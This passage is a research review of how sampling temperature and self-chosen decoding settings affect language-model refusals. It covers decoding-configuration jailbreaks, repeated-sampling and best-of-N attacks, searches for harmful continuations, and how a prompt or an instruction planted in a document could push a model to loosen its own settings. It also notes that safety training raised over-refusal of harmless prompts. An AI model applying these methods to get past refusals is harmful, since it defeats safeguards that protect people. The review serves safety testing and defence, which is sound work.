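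Some flips are to or from a partial answer rather than between refusal and full compliance. Across all four temperatures, 24.9% of prompts received more than one label. The share falls to 17.8% if partial answers count as compliance, and to 11.4% if they count as refusals. Full compliance was least common at temperature 1.0, at 3.0% of responses. Larsen suggests that the text may have become less coherent at that temperature, so the lower figure is not clear evidence of safer behaviour. Labels varied most for requests for copyrighted text, where it is often unclear whether a model should refuse, and least for requests about self-harm.

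Repeated attempts again expose more failures. Of the 3,504 combinations of model and prompt, 454 (13%) produced full compliance at least once in 20 attempts. Larsen calculates that in half of these 454 cases, an attacker would expect to succeed within about two tries. That estimate excludes prompts that never produced full compliance and includes prompts that the model answers nearly every time, so it does not describe a typical refusal.

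These flips also make safety tests less reliable. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single greedy response matched the majority label of five runs for 98.7% of prompts. At temperature 1.0, a single response matched for 90.3% of prompts, and the majority of three runs matched for only 94.8%. If a model chooses its own temperature, testers would need more runs wherever it chooses higher values.

### Where temperature makes little difference

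Dimino, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) found a much smaller effect in *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services*. They tested nine models on 989 requests for help with financial misconduct. A system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's request) told each model to play a former rogue trader who explains financial crime without moral judgement. They counted an attack as successful if at least two of three judge models found usable harmful instructions in the response.

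In tests by Dimino and colleagues, attacks on models at temperature 0 succeeded between 53.3% and 91.7% of the time. Raising the temperature to 1.0 changed the success rate by between −2.5 and +3.4 percentage points, with an average of +1.1. They describe this as a consistent increase across most models, but chance alone could move a single run by up to about a point. Their measure of severity changed by at most 0.015 on a scale from −0.6 to 0.5. Adapting requests over several turns had a far larger effect than temperature. The success rate against Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B rose from 53.3% to 53.9% when the temperature was raised to 1.0, but to 95.9% when another model adapted its requests over up to five turns at temperature 0.

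*Strong but Brittle* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that varying the temperature between 0 and 1.6 had only a marginal effect on jailbreaks that interfere with a model's reasoning before it answers.

The effect of decoding settings can also depend on the attack. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) kept each jailbreak fixed and changed only an ordinary system prompt, such as one describing a personality. At temperature 0, changing the personality prompt raised one attack's success rate against Llama-2-7B from 2% to 58% on a set of 50 requests, although the same personality prompts had no effect on that model in two other test sets. Attack success differed between system prompts at every temperature tested, but the pattern varied from one attack to another.

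Much of the disagreement comes from where each experiment starts. Howard and colleagues measured how many of a model's refusals survived sampling, so the number of refusals could only fall. Dimino and colleagues began with attacks that mostly worked. A higher temperature takes probability away from the most likely token, as in the two-token example, even when that token begins a compliant answer, so some successful attacks can turn into refusals. This may be why Qwen3-8B's attack success rate fell from 86.7% to 84.2%. Dimino and colleagues offer a related explanation, that added noise disrupts the coherence a successful attack needs.

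The measures also differ. Larsen's flip rate counts every change, but an overall success rate can stay the same when results for individual prompts change in opposite directions. The temperature range matters too, because Dimino and colleagues tested only up to 1.0, and at that temperature Howard and colleagues still found an average of 96.8% of refusals intact.

None of this fully explains Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B, which still resisted nearly half of the requests at temperature 0, so a higher temperature could have turned many refusals into compliance. Its refusals may not have depended on temperature, or new refusals may have offset the lost ones, but the overall rates don't show which. Together, the experiments suggest that temperature matters most for borderline refusals and repeated attempts, and least for the average success of a jailbreak that already works.

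### Why the first few tokens matter

Refusals may be fragile because safety training mainly shapes the first few tokens of a response, a finding Howard and colleagues take from Qi, Panda and colleagues' *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2025). After "I'm sorry, but I", a refusal is by far the most natural continuation. If sampling happens to produce a compliant opening instead, helpful text becomes the natural continuation, and the model's safety training gives it less guidance from there. One unlikely draw at the start could therefore change the whole answer, while the same draw fifty tokens into a refusal would usually change only its wording.

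Several of Howard and colleagues' results fit this account. Of Qwen2.5-7B's 91 greedy refusals of harmful JailbreakBench requests, 87 began with "I'm sorry, but I". Across all seven models, only 31 of 8,512 greedy refusals opened as if to comply and then explicitly declined, and in 29 of these the model declined before giving any of the requested content.

Stronger evidence comes from changing the opening directly. Howard and colleagues tested SafeDecoding, an existing method that uses a second, safety-trained model to steer the first two tokens, on Llama-3.1-8B, and sampled the remaining tokens ordinarily at temperature 2. The model still refused 99.7% of the JailbreakBench requests it had refused under greedy decoding, compared with 92.0% without the steering. But the second model pushed towards refusal in general, and the share of harmless JailbreakBench requests that received an answer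 fell from 88.1% to 33.9%. The experiment therefore shows how much a forced opening can affect refusal, but gives less evidence about how often an opening sampled by chance changes the outcome.

Other measurements suggest that an unusual opening seldom leads to compliance. At temperature 2, 43% of Qwen2.5-7B's samples for those 91 harmful requests differed from the greedy opening within the first four tokens. Yet in the main experiment, 93.4% of the model's refusals on JailbreakBench remained refusals at that temperature. Most of the samples with different openings must therefore have ended in a refusal with different wording, such as a warning that the request is illegal.

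The model's internal state may explain this. A simple classifier applied to this state at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything, can predict almost perfectly whether the greedy answer will be a refusal. It scored between 0.992 and 0.996 for the seven models, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. So information about the likely refusal is present before the first token is sampled, and it could influence later tokens even if the answer opens oddly. But this correlation does not establish that the information causes the refusal.

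Departing from the usual opening may still weaken a refusal. Howard and colleagues tracked an internal feature of Qwen2.5-7B that tends to be active when the model refuses. In samples that repeated the opening produced by greedy decoding, the feature was active at 56% of the first four positions. In samples that opened with a recognised refusal in different words, it was active at only 26%. The main experiment stopped each answer at 128 tokens, so it is not known whether these refusals are more likely to give way later in a long answer.

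The change in wording also affects how researchers should count refusals. Among Qwen2.5-7B's refusals of harmful requests, the share with a conventional opening fell from 75.8% at temperature 1 to 51.1% at temperature 2. A program that searches for phrases such as "I'm sorry" would count many of the others as compliance and so exaggerate the effect of temperature. In a test by Park and colleagues on 100 responses, GPT-4's judgments matched those of human reviewers 92% of the time, while the results of searching for refusal phrases matched them only 62% of the time.

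When a model sets its own temperature, the temperature of the first few tokens may affect refusal more than the average over the response. A policy that chose a low temperature for those tokens and a higher one afterwards could keep most of its refusals, while a policy with the same average but a high temperature at the start could lose more of them. Larsen and Howard et al. both used a single temperature throughout each response, so their results can't separate the effect of the opening temperature from that of the average.

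## What did attacks that change only the decoding settings show?

The experiments in the previous section used a few temperatures chosen in advance. An attacker can instead try many settings and keep the most harmful answer. This kind of jailbreak, which doesn't change the weights or the request, is called a decoding-configuration attack. The best-known example succeeded on almost every request in its test set, but later researchers found that much of this success came from the large number of attempts.

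### The original attack

Huang, Gupta and colleagues introduced the attack in *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation* (ICLR 2024). They tested 11 open-weight models with 49 settings of temperature, top-p or top-k, with and without a system prompt, and reported success rates above 95%.

Only two of the 11 models, the 7B and 13B chat versions of Llama 2, had documented safety training, so the results for the other nine provide little evidence about whether decoding settings can undo such training. For the two Llama 2 models, Huang and colleagues sampled eight answers per variant, or 392 per request.

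Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) explain in *Comparison requires valid measurement* how the attack's successes were counted. For each request, a scoring model picked the most harmful-looking of the 392 answers, and a separate classifier judged only that one. If the classifier labelled it harmful, the attack counted as successful on that request, even if the other 391 answers were refusals.

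This rule also affected a comparison with GCG, an attack that searches for a string of text to add to the request. On Llama 2 13B, Huang and colleagues reported success rates of 89% for their own attack and 31% for GCG. But GCG had only one answer per request, so the comparison doesn't show which attack is more effective.

### What 392 attempts can do

Suppose that each attempt at a request succeeds with probability *p*. One attempt then fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance of at least one success is therefore

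$$P(\text{at least one success}) = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

For 392 attempts to reach 95%, *p* needs to be only about 0.76%. With one attempt per variant, or 49 in total, *p* would have to be about 5.9%.

| Chance per attempt | 12 attempts | 100 attempts | 392 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.2% | 9.5% | 32.4% |
| 0.76% | 8.7% | 53.4% | 95.0% |
| 5% | 46.0% | 99.4% | Almost 100% |

The formula works well for a single request at fixed settings, because each answer uses new random numbers. It can be badly wrong for an average over different requests because, as with the lost refusals in the previous section, the successful attempts may be concentrated in a few of them. With an average chance of 0.76% per attempt, 392 attempts at each of 100 requests could succeed on about 95 of them, or on only one if that request produced all the successes. A success rate of 95% therefore means that nearly every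 request had some chance of producing an answer that the classifier would label harmful, but we can't tell from it how large those chances were.

Repeated attempts also give the classifier that judges the answers more chances to make mistakes. If it wrongly labelled 0.76% of refusals as harmful, with each error independent of the others, a model that always refused would appear to fail on 95% of requests after 392 attempts. Using a separate scoring model to pick the answer gives limited protection, because Huang and colleagues trained that model in the same way as the classifier, so the two may make similar mistakes.

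### Worse settings or more attempts?

Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment on the two Llama 2 chat models to separate the effect of the settings from the effect of the number of attempts. They sampled 49 answers to each of 100 requests under each of the 49 variants, and also tried higher temperatures than the original attack used.

On the 13B model, a single attempt succeeded about 20% of the time at all but the highest temperatures. But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 attempts rose steadily as the settings became more random. Higher temperatures made many requests less likely to succeed on any one attempt, but gave a small chance to others that had almost none at lower temperatures.

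As a simplified example, suppose that under one setting a model always answers 20 of 100 harmful requests and never the other 80. Trying each request once gets 20% of them answered, and trying each 49 times gets the same 20%. Under a more random setting, the model answers those 20 requests 84% of the time and the other 80 requests 4% of the time. Trying each request once still gets 20% answered on average, but trying each 49 times gets about 89% answered at least once.

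Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that the attack succeeds because it combines random settings with many attempts, not because of the settings alone. This conclusion fits the 13B model better than the 7B model, where the success rate of a single attempt also rose clearly with temperature.

Repeated attempts can be effective even when the attacker leaves the settings alone. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, asked Llama 2 7B chat each of 50 harmful requests 100 times, using the default temperature of Ollama, a program for running open-weight models. With one answer per request, none of their three judging methods found a success. With 100 answers, the success rate depended heavily on the method:

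| How the answers were judged | Requests with at least one success |
|---|---|
| No listed refusal phrase | 100% |
| Classifier from Huang and colleagues | 80% |
| Qwen3-30B, scoring how specific and convincing the answer is | 50% |
| Informal reading by a person | About 42% |

The 80% figure is the most comparable to the original attack's result because it uses the same classifier. It suggests that an attacker could achieve much of the reported success without changing any settings, although the requests and the number of attempts differed. The two lower figures suggest that the classifier counted many answers as successes even though they were of little use to an attacker. Nguyen and colleagues found incoherent text among the answers that passed the phrase check. They did not repeat the experiment or validate the Qwen3 judge, so even the 50% figure is uncertain.

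Repeated sampling also strengthens jailbreaks that change the prompt. In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) took existing attacks that usually test one greedy answer and had them sample many answers at a single fixed temperature. This raised success rates by up to 37 percentage points with the same amount of compute.

In another experiment, Chouldechova and colleagues sent Llama 2 7B chat 160 unmodified requests from an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreak methods. With 50 attempts per request at a high temperature, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The earlier comparison had reported 88% for its best jailbreak, though it used a different judge. The 83% probably overstates the danger, because some of the requests were not really harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues considered only one of the ten requests about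 political activities a clear violation of the policy it was meant to test.

Preventing users from changing the settings would therefore stop only part of this attack, because they could still ask repeatedly if the model chose its own settings. A policy that chooses temperatures at random, like the one in Introspective LLM, would also vary the settings between attempts, so the attacker wouldn't have to. How much this helped the attacker would depend on how many refusals gained a small chance of failure at the temperatures the policy chose, and nobody has measured that number.

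### Why some requests never break

In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker makes many attempts at a request, usually with small random changes to its text, and needs only one to succeed. It is not a pure decoding-configuration attack, but it provides the most data on how success grows with the number of attempts. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, found that the attack success rate (ASR) after *N* attempts approximately follows a power law:

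$$-\log(\text{ASR}) = aN^{-b}$$

Here *a* and *b* are constants that differ between models. When the success rate is high, the left side is close to the share of requests still unbroken. That share follows a power law, which falls more slowly than the exponential we would see if every request had the same chance of breaking. The decline slows because the easy requests break early and the remaining ones are harder.

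The pattern has exceptions. According to *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025), Llama 3 8B Instruct failed faster than any power law would predict, because it had no group of very resistant requests. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) describes the opposite case, in which some requests succeeded on nearly every attempt while many never succeeded in 100. Some of those might still succeed with more attempts, since a request with a 1% chance per attempt has a 37% chance of failing 100 times in a row.

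Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that the power law is only an approximation whose exponent changes as *N* grows. His alternative gives each attempt a success probability of

$$p = e^{-\alpha - \eta/T}$$

with a maximum of 1. The barrier *α* depends on the request, *η* also depends on the random change to it, and *T* is the temperature. Raising the temperature weakens only the second barrier, whereas in the two-token example it shrinks the whole gap between refusal and compliance. Biroli fitted this formula to five open-weight models, mostly by adding noise to the numerical form of the request. Using data from up to 100 variations per request, it predicted success rates for up to 10,000.

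His estimates also show how much requests differ in difficulty. A request one standard deviation harder than the typical one was about 6.6 times less likely to succeed on each attempt against Llama 3.1 8B, but only 1.7 times less likely against Qwen2.5-3B. A single average success rate would therefore predict the results of repeated attempts much less accurately for the Llama model.

### Results on newer models

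*ShallowDefend* (2026), by Ma, Liu and colleagues, contains the closest recent test of the original attack. They sampled 12 answers to each of 104 harmful requests from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, using various combinations of temperature, top-p and top-k. A system prompt told the models to assess the user's intent and write either "comply" or "refuse" before answering. Some versions of the prompt added a third option, to redirect the user safely. At most 9% of requests produced a harmful answer in at least one of the 12 samples.

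This seems far safer than the 95% reported in 2024, but it came from far fewer attempts. As the first table shows, a 0.76% chance per attempt gives 8.7% after 12 attempts and 95% after 392. The new result could therefore reflect the same weakness, or it could come from about nine fragile requests and many that never fail. Ma and colleagues attribute the low rate to chat training, which they say the attack's original targets lacked. But those targets included the two Llama 2 chat models, so chat training can't be the whole explanation.

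Other newer models remain sensitive to their decoding settings. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested two reasoning models that had received additional safety training. Attacks generally succeeded more often as the temperature rose or the sampling cutoffs became looser, and temperature had the largest effect.

### Searching for harmful answers

Random sampling is an inefficient way to find rare answers because it mostly produces common ones. In *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* (2025, later presented at MLSys 2026), Lin, Suri and colleagues treat the task as a search. They ask whether, for a given model, request and decoding settings, any harmful answer has a probability above a chosen threshold. They call this the jailbreak oracle problem.

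Greedy decoding gives only one answer to check for each prompt, but with sampling, the number of possible answers grows exponentially with length. If the decoder allows ten tokens at each step, there are 10²⁰ possible answers of 20 tokens.

Longer answers are also less probable, whatever they contain, so the threshold has to depend on length:

$$\tau(n) = \varepsilon \cdot L_n$$

*L*ₙ is the average probability of the first *n* tokens of a sampled answer. Lin and colleagues estimated this average from harmless requests. In their main experiments, they set *ε* to 0.0001, so a harmful answer counted if it was at least one ten-thousandth as probable as the average.

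Their program, Boa, begins by sampling ten answers in the usual way. If none is harmful, it explores other possible continuations, giving priority to partial answers that a judge model considers most promising and discarding those below the threshold. Lin and colleagues ran it for up to ten minutes on each of 128 harmful requests and compared it with ordinary sampling that processed as many tokens. These are the shares of requests for which each method found a harmful answer under the models' usual settings:

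| Model | Ordinary sampling | Boa |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 91.4% | 95.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 3.9% | 7.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 24.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10.9% | 13.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 32.0% | 34.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 14.1% | 21.1% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 14.1% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 4.7% | 7.8% |

When Boa doesn't find a harmful answer, that is often weak evidence that none exists, because many searches run out of time. For Llama 3.1 8B, Boa ran out of time on 69.5% of requests and completed the search without finding a harmful answer on only about 6%. For the 70B version, it completed the search on about 45%.

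Lin and colleagues compare their threshold to a jailbreak that appears once in 10,000 generations, but this is misleading because the threshold is relative. If the average probability of a 20-token answer is one in a million, Boa accepts harmful answers with a probability as low as one in ten billion, which users would almost never see. Many different harmful answers could also each fall below the threshold and still add up to a noticeable risk. The search therefore finds harmful answers that are possible but doesn't measure how often users would receive one.

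On Llama 3.1 8B, Boa found harmful answers to 24.2% of requests with the default top-p cutoff, but to more than 90% when the decoder always kept a fixed number of tokens. Top-p can remove every alternative when refusal is very likely, as in the two-token example. Keeping a fixed number of tokens always leaves alternatives for the search to explore, however improbable.

For 30 of the 128 requests, the search failed under the default settings but succeeded under the alternatives. Lin and colleagues think safety training may be too closely fitted to the default settings, as Huang and colleagues had suggested. The results also fit a simpler explanation, that the default cutoff excludes harmful continuations that safety training made unlikely but did not remove. In either case, a model that could loosen its own cutoff might allow those continuations again, so safety tests would need to cover the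 full range of cutoffs it can choose.

### Training against the attack

Huang and colleagues also tested a defence, in which they did safety training on answers sampled under many decoding settings instead of one default setting. This reduced the attack's success rate, but not to zero. The method is difficult to apply to self-set decoding, because a model that changes its settings at every token can produce far more combinations of settings than developers could include in training.

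Other kinds of safety training have also made models more resistant to changed settings. Lin and colleagues tested a model trained with latent adversarial training, which teaches a model to behave safely even when its internal state is disturbed. Boa found no harmful answers under the default settings, and only 2.3% of requests produced one when the decoder chose each token from a fixed number of candidates.

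Ma and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train their models to choose "refuse" in harmful conversations and "comply" in harmless ones. Before this training, random sampling occasionally changed Llama's decision from "refuse" to "comply", and about two-thirds of the resulting answers were harmful. After it, such changes almost never occurred under any of the settings tested. But the trained models also refused more harmless requests. With the two-option version, the refusal rate on harmless XSTest prompts rose from 8.0% to 20.4% for Llama and from 14.8% to 26.4% for Qwen3.

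## Could a prompt make a model loosen its own settings?

A decoding-configuration attack normally requires access to the settings, which many providers no longer give their users. Self-set decoding could open another route, because the model adjusts its settings to the text it reads. Someone who can only write prompts may therefore be able to influence the settings indirectly, and looser settings can weaken refusal.

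### How much loosening would it take?

Experiments at fixed temperatures support the claim that looser settings can weaken refusal, but the size of the effect varies widely. The effect was clear at temperature 2 in *Refusal-Gated Decoding* but very small in experiments by Dimino and colleagues. They recommend testing each model at several temperatures to see whether sampling makes it less safe. If a model passes, an attacker gains little by influencing its temperature within the tested range.

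*Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models* reports a sharper change at an ordinary temperature. Jailbreak prompts from WildJailbreak succeeded markedly more often against both models it tested once the temperature exceeded 0.8. Models that set their own temperature often set it close to 0.8, so even a small increase could matter for models like these, though the threshold may differ for others.

### Asking AutoDeco for more variety

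The most direct evidence that a prompt can change the settings comes from AutoDeco. When Wang and colleagues added the sentence "I hope the answers can be more innovative and diverse" to a creative prompt, the predicted temperature and top-p both rose. Both fell when they instead asked for answers "as certain as possible". Nobody had trained the prediction heads to follow such instructions, but the hidden state they take as input presumably carries information about what the user has asked for.

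This effect appeared only occasionally across different prompts, so Wang and colleagues tried to make it reliable. They added instructions about variety to some of the training prompts and used a ranking loss, which penalises predictions that come in the wrong order. The heads learned to predict higher values when the prompt asked for more variety than when it gave no such instruction, and lower values when it asked for less. After a small number of training steps, Wang and colleagues tested the result on 100 questions:

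| Instruction | Average temperature | Moved in the requested direction | Average top-p | Moved in the requested direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less variety | 0.61 | 99% | 0.73 | 97% |
| None | 0.72 | – | 0.79 | – |
| More variety | 0.82 | 96% | 0.83 | 85% |

The paper's introduction describes the 0.11 drop in temperature as an immediate response to a prompt, but the results give the same figure as the effect after targeted training. Wang and colleagues give no average for the effect before that training.

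Control was also imprecise. When the prompt demanded no randomness, the average temperature fell only modestly instead of approaching zero. A ranking loss may be part of the reason, since it trains the heads on the direction of a change but not its size. Wang and colleagues suspect that finer control would require training the language model and the heads together. They left the feature out of the models they released, so users of those models could rely only on the effect that occasionally appears without training.

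### What a change of 0.1 would do

In the two-token example, where the refusal token has a logit 4 higher than the compliant one, compliance rises from 0.39% at temperature 0.72 to 0.76% at 0.82. The risk nearly doubles but stays below the 1.8% at temperature 1 and far below the 11.9% at temperature 2. A model that followed this instruction could therefore still refuse more reliably than one that sampled at temperature 1 with no cutoff. The difference matters more over repeated attempts, because the chance of at least one compliant opening in 100 independent attempts rises from 32% to 53%.

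These figures leave out AutoDeco's cutoff, which changes the result. The table below shows the probability of compliance under the experiment's average settings for a firm refusal, with a logit gap of 4, and a weak one, with a gap of 1.

| Instruction | Firm refusal, no cutoff | Firm refusal, with cutoff | Weak refusal, no cutoff | Weak refusal, with cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less variety | 0.14% | 0% | 16.3% | 0% |
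| None | 0.39% | 0% | 20.0% | 0% |
| More variety | 0.76% | 0% | 22.8% | 22.8% |

For the firm refusal, the refusal token holds more than 99% of the probability under every instruction, so the cutoff always excludes the compliant token. For the weak refusal, the refusal token holds 80.0% when there is no instruction, just enough to meet the cutoff of 0.79 alone. Asking for more variety reduces its share to 77.2% and raises the cutoff to 0.83, so the decoder has to include the compliant token, which raises the probability of compliance from zero to 22.8%.

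The same kind of jump occurs for any gap between about 0.95 and 1.3. This range is narrow, and nobody has measured how many harmful requests fall within it. But an attacker can reword a request many times, and some versions may fall within it.

### Why the average can mislead

The calculation applies the average settings to the opening token, but Wang and colleagues averaged over whole responses, and the settings at the opening could be quite different. Suppose a prompt raised the temperature of the first four tokens of a 200-token response from 0.72 to 1.5 and left the rest alone. The average would rise only to about 0.74, but with no cutoff, the chance of a compliant opening token would rise from 0.39% to 6.5%. Alternatively, the whole increase to 0.82 could come after the opening, where it would probably matter much less.

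We have some reason to expect a model to choose higher temperatures at the start of an answer. Zhou and colleagues found that, on average across mathematics problems, Introspective LLM began with higher temperatures and lowered them as the answer went on. Varied openings are useful in mathematics because they lead to different approaches. If the same pattern held for harmful requests, the model would sample most randomly at the tokens where refusals are probably most fragile.

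In models that reason before they answer, the important tokens may come later. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) used a classifier on the hidden state to estimate, at each token, how strongly a model was heading towards refusal. This score dropped sharply in the last few tokens before the answer in reasoning models with poor safety results, but fell little or not at all in models with better results, such as Qwen3-thinking. Training can also move the important tokens. When Ma and colleagues trained models to choose "comply" or "refuse" before answering, the probabilities changed most around that decision, not at the first token. In such models, a high temperature around the decision could matter more than a high temperature at the start of the response.

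### Prompts that don't mention randomness

A prompt can also affect the temperature without asking for more variety. Kong and Lin's Scenario-Actor raises it for playful prompts and brainstorming. In simulated social interactions, it chose temperatures from 0.67 to 1.16, a much larger difference than the shift in AutoDeco's average. In the two-token example with no cutoff, compliance would rise from 0.25% at the lowest of these temperatures to 3.1% at the highest.

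The average temperature in these interactions also rose by about 0.16 as the conversations went on. A user might therefore be able to raise the temperature with playful conversation before making a harmful request. It is unclear how well this would work, because the request would also affect how the system classified the situation.

Unusual wording alone may not produce an extreme temperature. The school mathematics problems that Scenario-Actor misread were almost equally close to all nine of its situations, and it gave them moderate temperatures within a narrow range. An attacker would probably need text that clearly resembled play or brainstorming.

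Presenting a harmful request as a hard puzzle, rather than making it plainly, might also raise the temperature, since Introspective LLM sets higher temperatures for harder mathematics problems. Nobody has tested this.

These results show that the settings depend on the text, but not that an attacker can control them. An attacker would have to raise the temperature at the right token without also making the model more likely to refuse. If they could download the model, they could search automatically for text that does this. ThermoAsk would be an easier target, since they could tell the model which temperature to request.

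### What would an attacker gain?

Prompting a model to loosen its own settings matters mainly for models on a company's servers, because anyone who runs an open-weight model can already choose its settings. But a prompt to a hosted model already influences the logits, which is often more effective than changing the settings, as Dimino and colleagues showed with attacks over several turns. Influence over the settings would probably add little to a jailbreak that already worked.

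Such a prompt could help an attacker more if the provider had relied on greedy decoding or a low fixed temperature to keep answers consistent. With those settings, repeating a request mostly produces the same answer. If the provider then let the model set its own decoding, and the model responded to requests for variety, users could make its answers vary, and repeated attempts would become more useful.

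A request for more variety is also harmless in itself. A filter for dangerous content could still catch a harmful request that came with it, but there would be nothing to flag in the instruction. Someone other than the user could also change the model's settings by putting such an instruction in a web page or file that the model reads.

### How self-set decoding could make refusals firmer

The same mechanism could strengthen refusals. The token-level policy that Su and colleagues trained learned to sample almost deterministically more often at low-entropy tokens, where the model was already confident, and usually kept more randomness at high-entropy tokens. It also mostly chose the best fixed setting, which was greedy decoding on mathematics problems without step-by-step prompting.

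A firm refusal also begins with a low-entropy token. If the policy treated this token like a confident step in a calculation, it would choose greedy decoding, and the probability of compliance in the two-token example would fall from 1.8% to zero. But it is uncertain whether the policy would do this, because Su and colleagues' training skipped tokens this probable, so the policy would have to generalise from less certain ones.

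Lowering the temperature makes whichever token ranks first more likely, whether or not it begins a refusal. Suppose a jailbreak gives the compliant token a logit 2 higher than the refusal token's. The model complies 88.1% of the time at temperature 1, but 98.2% at 0.5. A policy that lowers the temperature when the model is confident would therefore make some successful jailbreaks more reliable.

Self-set decoding could make firm refusals more reliable but borderline ones less so. When refusal and compliance have similar logits, the entropy is high, and a policy that keeps or adds randomness at uncertain tokens would leave the outcome more to chance. The average refusal rate might improve even as the model became less reliable on the requests an attacker would choose.

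### How the training objective affects the result

Whether a policy raises or lowers the temperature at a refusal depends partly on what its training rewards. AutoDeco's heads learn to make the next token in the training text as likely as possible. If they trained on refusals, the temperature would come to match how consistently the training texts refused. Let *q* be the share of those texts that comply at a point where the refusal token's logit is 4 higher. Considering only these two tokens and no cutoff, the temperature that makes the texts most likely is

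$$T = \frac{4}{\ln\left(\frac{1-q}{q}\right)}$$

If 1.8% of the texts comply, the best temperature is 1, because the model's probabilities already match the data. It rises to 1.36 if 5% comply, falls to 0.58 if 0.1% comply, and approaches zero if every text refuses. Developers could therefore train the heads to make refusals firmer by using texts that refuse consistently, provided that the hidden state distinguishes harmful requests from others. AutoDeco's corrections for easy and very unlikely tokens would shift these temperatures somewhat, in opposite directions.

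Introspective LLM and the policy from Su and colleagues both learn from a task reward for correct answers. When training contains only mathematics problems, this reward has no direct bearing on refusal. If training included harmful requests and rewarded any complete, useful answer, refusals would get no reward, and training would favour the temperatures that led to compliance.

A reward could also give credit for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. As long as refusal was the model's most likely response to a harmful request, a lower temperature would earn more reward, so the policy would learn to make refusals more consistent. For a harmless request that the model wrongly refused, a higher temperature would earn more. The policy would have to tell the two kinds of request apart. If it couldn't, lowering the temperature for both would make the model refuse more harmful requests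 but also wrongly refuse more harmless ones.

### An experiment that would decide it

No published study appears to have compared refusals under fixed and self-set decoding in the same model. AutoDeco would be a good system to test because its heads leave the language model's weights unchanged, so any difference in refusals could only come from the settings.

The test set in *Refusal-Gated Decoding* would suit this purpose. It has 1,300 prompts that a model should refuse and 1,350 that it should answer. The harmless prompts matter because a model that refused everything would otherwise look safest. Each prompt would need the same number of samples under every condition.

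The experiment would need to compare self-set decoding with several fixed settings. Two of these, greedy decoding and temperature 1, are common choices. A third, fixed at the average temperature and top-p that the heads chose, would show whether varying the settings from token to token has any effect of its own.

Researchers would then repeat every condition twice, once with an added request for more variety and once with a request for less. They would need to do this under fixed decoding too, because the request also changes the logits. Suppose asking for more variety raised compliance with harmful requests from 2% to 5% under fixed decoding, and from 2% to 8% under self-set decoding. The extra 3 points would be evidence that the request also had an effect through the settings. Without the fixed-decoding runs, researchers might attribute all 6 points to the settings.

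The researchers would also have to record the temperature and top-p at each of the first few tokens. For reasoning models, they should also record these settings around the end of the reasoning and at the start of the answer. This would show whether the heads loosen or tighten the settings where the model decides whether to refuse.

Detecting a small effect would require many samples. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.39% to 0.76% at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 6,500 independent samples per condition. Ten samples for each of the 1,300 harmful prompts would give 13,000, but samples from the same prompt are not fully independent, so even 13,000 might be barely enough.

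Researchers could first run a test that takes much less compute because it generates no text. A model's logits and the heads' predictions determine the exact probability of every possible first token before the model writes anything. Researchers could calculate these probabilities for each harmful prompt with and without the request for variety, then repeat the calculation using the logits from the prompt with the request and the settings from the prompt without it. This would separate the request's effect on the logits from its effect on the settings at the first token. It would show whether the request loosens the settings at the start of a refusal, but not whether the model goes on to give a harmful answer.

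## Does choosing its own randomness make a model more or less honest?

A model's honesty depends on whether it says true things, shows the right degree of confidence in them, and reports its own settings truthfully. Lowering the temperature can make a model's answers more accurate while making it look more certain than it is, so letting a model choose its own randomness could make it more honest in one respect and less honest in another.

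If a model gives the correct answer a probability of 90%, sampling at temperature 1 will produce a wrong answer about one time in ten. These random errors are not lies, since deceiving requires giving an answer because it misleads. Experiments that vary the temperature measure how often a model is wrong, which doesn't establish whether it meant to deceive.

### Temperature and factual accuracy

Very high temperatures make models much less accurate. In *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness*, Fastowski, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2025) collected 1,000 questions per dataset that a model answered correctly at temperature 0, then asked each one ten times at temperatures from 0.2 to 2. Accuracy fell steadily in all five models, and in some cases the smaller ones lost over 60% of their accuracy. But accuracy could only fall, because the model had answered every question correctly at temperature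 0. In an ordinary test, sampling also turns some wrong answers into right ones.

Tests without this selection found little change between temperatures 0 and 1. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, asked about obscure facts on which sources disagree, such as whether Mother Teresa was born on 26 or 27 August 1910. The share of questions for which four recent models gave every verified answer changed by at most 0.46 percentage points, or about five of the 1,094 questions. In *MemoReason* (2026), OLMo-3-7B's accuracy on questions about real facts was 69.7% at temperature 0, 69.4% at 0.5 and 68.8% at 1, well within the margin of error. *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that Llama-3-8B scored two points higher at temperature 0.3 than with greedy decoding, but on only 100 questions.

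The average changes little partly because a lower temperature favours the most likely answer whether or not it is right. Suppose a model is split 60 to 40 between two answers. Greedy decoding always gives the first answer, which raises the chance of a correct answer from 60% to 100% if the first is right and lowers it from 40% to zero if the second is right. If the first answer is right for 60% of such questions, overall accuracy rises from 52% to 60%, but the model gives the same wrong answer every time to each of the other 40%.

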